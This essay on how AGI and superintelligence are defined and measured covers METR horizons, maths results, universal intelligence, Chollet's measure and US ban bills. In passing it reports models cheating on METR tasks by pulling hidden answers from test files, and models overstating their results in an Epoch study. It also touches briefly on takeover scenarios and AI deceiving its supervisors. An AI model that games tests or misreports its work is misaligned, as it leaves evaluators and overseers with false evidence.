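Newer models also cheat more, for instance by extracting a hidden answer from the test's files. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how the testers counted such attempts.

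| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

METR released a new set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original data. But most of the human times in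 the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is largely a judgment of how long a person would need.

Doublings may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

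An AI with a time horizon of a week fails half the tasks that take people a week, and those times come only from people who succeeded, so the horizon doesn't make the AI better than them. An AI's success also varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

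OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. AI has a 50% success rate on tasks of this kind that take people around two hours.

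In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even larger difference at an 80% success rate. He puts the horizon at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. But the 80% figure is very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 15% of a researcher's requests are impossible or too vague to complete, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but nobody knows exactly how many requests are faulty. The difference at 50% is harder to dismiss, and it shows that METR's horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job people can give an AI at work.

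### AI research

An AI can pass many coding tests without being able to decide what is worth building. Epoch AI tested this directly in October 2026 by asking whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, identify the human method as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper. Their score was the share of the human improvement that they achieved:

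share = (AI's method − starting method) ÷ (human method − starting method)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would have raised it to 51.5 and Fable 5's to 50.2. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

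Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Their training data included the human method, so their results measure recall as well as invention. This problem will recur with each new generation of models unless Epoch keeps finding methods published too recently to be in the training data.

Owen (2026) answers the title's question with "No" in the full report of the same name. That answer is fair for inventing a method like this one without help, but the human standard is higher than it looks. Many researchers try to improve training methods, and the ones who succeed publish, so the AI had to match a selected success rather than the average result of a researcher with the same budget. Most human researchers might also have scored close to zero. Because the test used only one human method, it can't show how models would do on others.

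According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. These graders knew the problems better than anyone, but they were unlikely to be neutral about rival answers to their own questions.

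METR found similar results with its new judgment tasks. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, they are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it.

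A comparison by cost gives a less one-sided result. METR compared what people and AI spend to speed up the training of a small language model, in a public contest where volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Six models had up to $10,000 each, and of these GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. AI was cheaper than people only on budgets below a limit of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The human figure is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are also older than the current models.

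### Open problems in mathematics

When an AI solves a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve, it is being compared with what humanity has achieved so far. No real test can come closer to the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for an ASI.

The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Generations of the world's best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, so the result is clearly beyond what any of them achieved alone, but it came from a person working with an AI.

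AI has also succeeded without a human partner. In October, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input.

These results show that AI can surpass the whole profession on particular problems. They don't show how often it does. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three withdrawals were due to a sign error. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Its success rate was therefore

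372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%

Without the number of problems attempted, a reader couldn't distinguish this model from one that had succeeded at 93% of 400 problems. The share it completely solved is even lower, because the 372 include problems it made progress on but didn't solve.

How impressive 9.3% is depends on whether the claim is about total output or about reliability on a single problem. No mathematician has ever made progress on 372 open problems at once, so the model's output is far beyond any individual's. But it will probably fail to solve any particular open problem.

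The choice of problems also favors the AI. Open problems are the ones people haven't solved, so people score zero on them by definition. Suppose mathematicians and an AI each work on the same 1,000 new problems for a year. The mathematicians solve 600 and the AI solves 500, including 450 that the mathematicians also solve. A comparison on the problems still open to mathematicians would count the 50 that only the AI solved and leave out the 150 that only the mathematicians solved.

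This selection matters more for an obscure question that three people once worked on for a week than for the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has measured how much effort people had put into most of the 372 problems. The AI also learned from what mathematicians had written, so its results build on the human work they are being compared with.

### Which definitions current systems meet

The table applies this evidence to the main definitions.

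| Definition | Verdict for late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman in a named domain | Met in some domains | Chess is the clearest case, and Go qualifies against normal play |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | Arguable | Models match experienced professionals on short tasks but do worse on open-ended ones |
| OpenAI's charter definition of AGI | Not met | Much paid work is physical, and agents fail many longer tasks |
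| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Not met | Doing tasks from a profession is not the same as carrying out the whole profession |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's smarter-than-human AI | Not shown | Nobody has run the comparison, and the known losses are serious |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's 1998 superintelligence | Not met | People are still better at several important kinds of intellectual work |
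| Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence | Not met | People can still compete in practically important domains |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Not met | AI has beaten whole fields on single problems, not on virtually all tasks |
| Altman's comparison with a president who uses AI | Impossible to test | A country can't give the same presidency to two candidates and compare the results |

Showing that a system fails a demanding definition is easier than showing that it meets one. If people do better at a few important tasks, the system isn't a superintelligence, but confirming that it is one would require testing it on thousands of tasks.

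Yudkowsky and Soares's lower threshold, smarter-than-human AI, is the hardest to judge. Proofs of famous conjectures count strongly in favor of current systems, and the definition allows a few losses. But current models' losses are concentrated in choosing what to investigate, noticing that their own experiment has failed, and working out what somebody wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems and then misunderstands the request. A capable person needs these three skills in almost every long project, so it is hard to call a system without them clearly better overall.

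The evidence also comes from several systems. OpenAI's 372 results came from an unreleased model, which might lack some of the weaknesses of the public models that Epoch tested on office work.

Some people at AI companies have announced that AGI is here, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman when he presented GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote in a November report on its research that "humans are still central to AI development". The two statements are compatible under a loose definition of AGI, but hard to reconcile under the stricter one in OpenAI's charter.

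One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* gives a more careful verdict because it first defines AGI, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. The article says Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. The verdict is one experienced user's impression, without a human group for comparison.

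Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a narrower claim when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, writing that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Top human intelligence is a demanding standard, and the claim doesn't imply that the model is better overall, but readers can't test the claim until he says which domains he means.

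## Definitions that do not use a human yardstick

Some definitions are based on how well a system achieves goals, how efficiently it learns, or how it affects the world, rather than on whether it outperforms people. These definitions usually still depend on people, because somebody has to choose the tasks, set a target or decide which effects matter.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express this as a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing one head is best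 if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its strategy.

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is one environment, and Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out a total reward above 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
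- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealized computer chosen in advance.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, even though a more complicated formula also fits them and gives 58 as the next number.

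Suppose there were only two environments: chess, and one that rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons. The numbers are invented, and a real description of chess would be much longer.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

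The learner's score is 0.9 ÷ 8 + 0.1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.113. The chess program's is 0.1 ÷ 8 + 1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.013. The learner scores about eight times as high despite playing chess badly. Legg and Hutter similarly expect Deep Blue to score below a very basic program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats them.

The formula specifies the task set and the aggregation rule exactly, which few of the human comparisons do. It puts no limit on computing power, and Legg and Hutter defend this by pointing out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because the rat's brain was smaller.

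Legg and Hutter still based their definition on ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and they support their use of Occam's razor by noting that using it helps people score well on IQ tests. They don't know how a human would score on their own measure. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for information from human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Until somebody measures people too, we can't conclude from a machine's high score that it is smarter than they are.

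Nobody can calculate the exact score of any real system, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore proposed a usable substitute. In the C-Test, which is older but related, test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as "a, d, g, j", and each question is graded by a computable kind of complexity. People have taken the C-Test, with plausible results, but it tests only prediction, not action.

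### AIXI, the highest possible scorer

AIXI, an agent Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible universal intelligence. It starts by giving every computable environment some probability, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI performs best on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Anyone who says yes gets the note, but he will shoot whoever says yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent agent has good reason to keep saying yes, while a less intelligent one that hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. So a single success or failure is poor evidence of intelligence.

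Nobody can build AIXI, because it relies on K and on infinitely many hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the end point of a scale that real systems can only approach. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so comparing it with a trained language model is fair only if AIXI receives the same training data. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses driving to show why prior knowledge matters. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about Earth, so nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving, but Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving.

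### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. The change hardly matters for very complex objects, but a 20-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

In the example, a machine with the rules of chess built in might describe chess in 3 bits and the alternating buttons in 10 bits. The chess program would score about 0.125 and the learner about 0.013. This reverses the ranking, even though neither agent has changed.

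In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the problem can be arbitrarily bad. They constructed reference machines that give heavy weight to an environment where any departure from one chosen way of behaving brings zero reward forever. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

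According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some poor choices also prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, although researchers had conjectured that it would eventually do so in any computable environment.

The best defense of the measure is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural machines. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate into a standard one, for example, still leaves someone to choose the standard machine. The measure is probably reliable for ranking a flexible learner above a chess program, but much less so for comparing two advanced systems with similar scores.

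### Tasks of no interest to anyone

Legg and Hutter use alternating between two buttons as an example of an environment, and few people would pay for an AI that was good at it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. A realistic description of a hospital or a law firm would need far more than 100 bits, so performance in such places contributes almost nothing to the score directly.

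Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a very high score would be powerful and flexible, with many potential uses. That is plausible for scores near the maximum, but it doesn't show that a slightly higher score means better medical or legal work. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which there is no obvious reason to give simple environments so much more weight.

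Changing which tasks count can make the measure more relevant. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests limiting it to a domain of interest, such as tasks where humans excel. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions the option of adjusting the complexity measure to reflect knowledge of the world. Genewein and colleagues would allow a restriction to tasks of "current and future human interest", though a strict restriction would invalidate many mathematical guarantees about AIXI. All these changes make the score more useful by reintroducing human knowledge or interests.

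### Are exact thresholds necessary?

Genewein and colleagues use universal intelligence to defend their loose descriptions of AGI and ASI. They argue that if intelligence lies on a continuous scale, nobody needs to know the exact score at which either begins, as long as an ASI scores much higher than an AGI.

This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to discuss how AI might get from one to the other, because that discussion doesn't need an exact boundary. But a contract or law that takes effect when a company builds an ASI does need one, and a score nobody can calculate can't provide it. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and their working descriptions compare AI with a median human and with large groups of experts.

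The scale may not be continuous either. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine on which the first action decides almost the whole score, so no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999. That machine is as contrived as their others, but it shows that a continuous scale requires a further assumption about the reference machine.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at a known task simply by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained on 45,000 years of play, using only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

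Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Value is how much people care about the task. Generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far a good solution has to go beyond what worked in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures both relative to the length of the shortest adequate solution.

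For example, two systems could both reach a skill of 0.8 at a task with a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs 0.3 of experience and the second needs 0.7. The first gets 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1, and the second gets 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. The first is therefore twice as intelligent on this measure, even though both are equally skilled.

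Legg and Hutter's score also favors fast learning, because slow learners collect less reward. But it gives full credit for knowledge that a developer built in, whereas Chollet's formula penalizes it. Chollet's exact formula, like theirs, is impractical because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general.

Chollet's formula contains no human score, but he calls a human frame of reference "necessary". No system is good at every conceivable task, so a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks. He thinks human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess today. He doesn't consider people universally intelligent. For example, they are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

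To compare intelligence fairly, Chollet would choose tasks that both sides can learn, make sure both start with similar knowledge, and set a level of skill that both can reach, such as a human expert's. The more intelligent side is the one that needs less experience to reach that level. By this definition, an AI that beats every expert after a million times as much practice wouldn't be more intelligent. It might still matter more, since a program that needed a thousand lifetimes of data to master hacking would be as dangerous as one that learned it quickly.

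Chollet put these ideas into practice in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of colored grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of an unstated rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language, only basic ideas about objects, goals, counting and geometry that people seem to be born with.

Aguilera Briones warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet also wrote that nobody should use the test on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Language models gain far more knowledge than that from their training, and showing them only three examples doesn't remove the advantage. High ARC scores are therefore better evidence of what such models can do than of how efficiently they learned to do it.

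### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, try to drop the human baseline that Chollet keeps. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that human intelligence only seems general because people don't notice what they can't do. Even Magnus Carlsen, they write, isn't objectively good at chess, only good for a human, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

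Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

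That answer is correct, but every physical machine is limited too, so by this standard nothing could be general. People who call humans general usually mean only that humans can learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees or chess programs can. The chess example also relies on a comparison, because it uses computers as the yardstick instead of humans.

Goldfeder and colleagues think human performance can be a useful reference point early in development but is the wrong target in the long run, because it limits tests to human tasks and constraints. Systems that learn by playing against themselves can pass the human level without imitating anyone. The researchers also consider it hopeless to test every skill separately, because the list of skills never ends. They would instead measure how fast a system learns new tasks.

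Learning speed alone isn't enough to rank two systems. One AI might reach the level of a good amateur at chess in an hour and never improve further, while another takes a week to surpass every human. Which AI counts as faster depends on the level of play the tester chooses, which is why Chollet insists on setting a level first. The tester also has to decide whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computing power.

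Goldfeder and colleagues' definition does set a level, measured against humans. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence must be able to adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and also to useful tasks that humans can't do. The definition doesn't specify which humans, by how much, or how quickly. "Any task" is a very strict requirement, while the standard in their abstract is only "anything important that we can do". They leave the meaning of "useful" open and mention economic value and social agreement as options, both of which depend on people.

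The proposal is more convincing as advice on what to test than as a replacement for comparison with humans. Learning speed is informative, particularly for tasks such as echolocation, where human performance is a useless standard. But testing whether a system meets the definition still requires measuring how well people do.

### Definitions by effect

Other definitions are based on what a system does, or could do, to the world rather than on how it compares with people on tests. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Another definition, used in one clause of a US bill, covers AI that could disempower humanity, meaning people would lose control over their own future.

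These definitions concern what most people care about, and they don't require anyone to compare skill at poetry with skill at mathematics. Their weakness is that an AI's effects depend on much more than its abilities, including what it costs to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall by a factor of at least four every year. At a factor of four, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI could therefore transform the economy by becoming cheap, without getting smarter or crossing any human threshold.

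An AI can also be dangerous before it reaches a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a takeover story that begins before its AIs are superintelligent. A system could be dangerous even earlier if it were very good at one thing, like the "Pandemic AI" that Hendrycks and colleagues define, but worse than most people at everything else.

An AI could also outperform every human at reasoning years before it could overpower them, and it might never be able to if they keep it contained. It might have no access to money, laboratories or the internet. Genewein and colleagues note that even an ASI would have to wait for experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, and that building things takes time, energy and materials. An AI that could overpower humans wouldn't necessarily have the goal of doing so.

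The larger problem with definitions by effect is that they can't be applied in time to give a warning. Historians can usually confirm that a technology transformed society only decades later, and letting an AI try to disempower humanity would be too dangerous a test. People who need a warning have to rely on partial tests, such as whether an AI can break into a well-defended network or deceive the people supervising it. Many of these tests again involve human opponents or experts. Disempowerment also measures an AI against humans, in this case everyone who might resist it.

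### What human comparison adds

Humans are a useful reference point because they are available for comparison and their abilities are familiar. It is easy to understand the claim that an AI diagnoses more cases correctly than a group of doctors. By contrast, nobody can run AIXI, and a universal intelligence score of 0.3 would mean little without the scores of some familiar agents.

Many practical decisions are also choices between an AI and a person. A hospital considering a diagnostic program needs to know whether the program makes fewer mistakes than the doctors who would otherwise do the work. It couldn't learn this from the program's learning speed or its performance across all computable environments. The right comparison is often with the people available rather than the best in the world.

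We also need to compare an AI with humans to judge whether people can supervise it. If engineers are much worse than the AI at finding flaws in a design, their approval is weak evidence that the design is safe. The AI's universal intelligence score wouldn't reveal this gap, because it doesn't measure the engineers' ability.

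## What the definitions do in bills, orders and public statements

By September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom had proposed banning superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). A ban needs a definition that a court can apply. The American bills take much of their wording from researchers' definitions, and small changes in that wording affect which systems the bills cover.

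### Hawley and Blumenthal's three traits

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill, S. 2938, that Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 for himself and Richard Blumenthal. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of three traits, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
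- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

Only the second trait compares the AI with people, and requiring the other two narrows the definition. An AI that outperformed every scientist but could only answer one question at a time would lack the first trait. It might still qualify if adding software that lets it work for days counted as an easy modification. The modification clause stops a developer from avoiding the definition by leaving out a feature that a customer could add in an afternoon, but the bill doesn't define "easily".

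The third trait is hard to rule out because the AI only has to "potentially exhibit" an ability that "could plausibly" defeat human control. The comparison with people is also less demanding than in most definitions of superintelligence, since the AI can qualify by matching humans, and "most" could mean 51% of domains. Elsewhere the bill describes AI as advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", so an AI could count as superintelligent under the bill while matching humans in fewer domains than that phrase describes.

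These problems matter little in this bill, because no penalty depends on the definition. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part if they used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a system, whether or not it was superintelligent. Those that failed to take part, whether or not they deployed the system, would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The definition matters only for the program's advice to Congress, for example on whether the systems it tests might become superintelligent and whether the government should nationalize their development. Officials who write that advice can explain what they take the word to mean.

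### Two wordings of the Sanders and Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on September 3, 2026, before introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released that day, applied the ban to AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A press release from Sanders's Senate office on the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

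When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23, the announcement used a third wording, an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" (reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The bill itself covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

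Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" means that an AI system must outperform humans, not just equal them. Changing "a broad range" to "most" increases the share of tasks on which it must do so. Suppose, for example, that a court has divided cognitive work into 100 domains and settled which humans to use for comparison.

| Hypothetical system | Wording of September 3 | Wording of September 23 | Second trait in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill |
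|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at chess and nothing else | Not covered | Not covered | Not met |
| Equals people in 35 domains and is worse in 65 | Probably covered | Not covered | Not met |
| Equals people in 90 domains and is worse in 10 | Covered | Not covered | Met |
| Is slightly better in 60 domains and worse in 40 | Covered | Covered | Met |
| Is far better in 99 domains | Covered | Covered | Met |

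The third system is about as good as a human at nearly everything, which is what many people mean by AGI. One objection to the first wording is therefore that it banned AGI under the name of superintelligence.

The objection had immediate practical importance because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the legislation, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. If Brockman was right that the model began the era of AGI, the first wording would have banned a product that people were already using. The new federal agency would also have had to supervise the model's destruction, because the summary gives it that duty for any superintelligence.

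Somebody who expects AGI to improve itself rapidly, as Good did, might want a ban on superintelligence to cover AGI too. The ban should then name AGI explicitly, because voters and legislators who hear "superintelligence" will expect the ban to allow a machine that is only as capable as a person.

The bill also pauses work on advanced AI, whatever its abilities, so developers of an AGI would probably have to stop under either wording. After the pause, the new department could approve an AGI under the second wording but never under the first.

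News reports can omit these distinctions. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the prohibited system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability", without saying that it must do so in most domains. That description could also cover a chess program, which exceeds human ability at chess.

### Which humans a court would choose

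Neither the September wordings nor the Hawley and Blumenthal bill specifies which humans AI must be compared with, and that may matter more than the choice between "match" and "exceed". As with programming, an AI can be worse than every lawyer at legal work and still outperform nearly all adults. If the same is true in medicine, accounting and most other skilled fields, the AI exceeds the typical adult in most domains but is still worse than every professional in their own field.

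Some models already on sale might therefore meet the stricter wording of September 23 if the court compares them with the typical adult, though no current model would if the comparison is with the best person in each field. The new wording resolves the objection about AGI only if the court chooses a fairly high reference point.

American courts often resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor, and they can refuse to enforce a law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A developer on trial would argue for the most capable human reference point, perhaps the best experts or even whole organizations. That reading would protect developers from unfair surprise, but the ban might then not apply until an AI had overtaken top experts in most fields.

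The bill's penalties also depend on what the developer knew. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions can face prison. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Developers whose own tests showed a model beating experts in nearly half the fields tested would find it hard to claim they had never considered the risk. That claim would be easier to make if they had run no tests, unless the law also required testing.

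### The separate test of power over humanity

Both versions add a second definition after the word "or", so an AI that loses to people in most domains could still fall under the ban. Hawley and Blumenthal instead join their traits with "and".

The September 3 version covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The September 23 version adds the ability to destroy humanity and drops "undermining". The deletion is an improvement, because a program that spread convincing rumors about an election might be said to undermine a government without threatening to disempower anyone. The addition makes it clearer that the ban covers an AI able to plan and release a deadly pandemic, even if that AI is worse than people at everything else.

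This definition by effect covers an AI that could destroy humanity, so the law can apply before one does. That ability is very hard to prove because nobody can safely let an AI try. A prosecutor would have to rely on expert testimony about smaller tests, and the experts could disagree.

The bill also names traits that might appear before superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan treats self-modification much more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for.

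If these traits alone are enough for a ban, the ban reaches far beyond superintelligence. It could cover a poker program, which deceives people when it bluffs. "Uplift" also brings back the comparison with humans, since it means how much better people do with the AI than without it. An AI might help a student a great deal and a professional weapons designer not at all, so the drafters would again have to specify which people they meant.

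### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025), sets a much higher standard than either bill. It describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A draft bill on data centers from Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes its call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

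| Part | Hawley and Blumenthal | Sanders and Casar, September 3 | Sanders and Casar, September 23 | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | "Human", not specified | "Human", not specified | "Human", not specified | "All humans" |
| Task set | Cognitive domains or tasks, including decision-making and learning | Cognitive domains or tasks | Cognitive domains | Cognitive tasks |
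| Aggregation rule | Most | A broad range | Most | Essentially all |
| Margin | None, since matching is enough | None, since matching is enough | Any lead | A significant lead |
| Conditions | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

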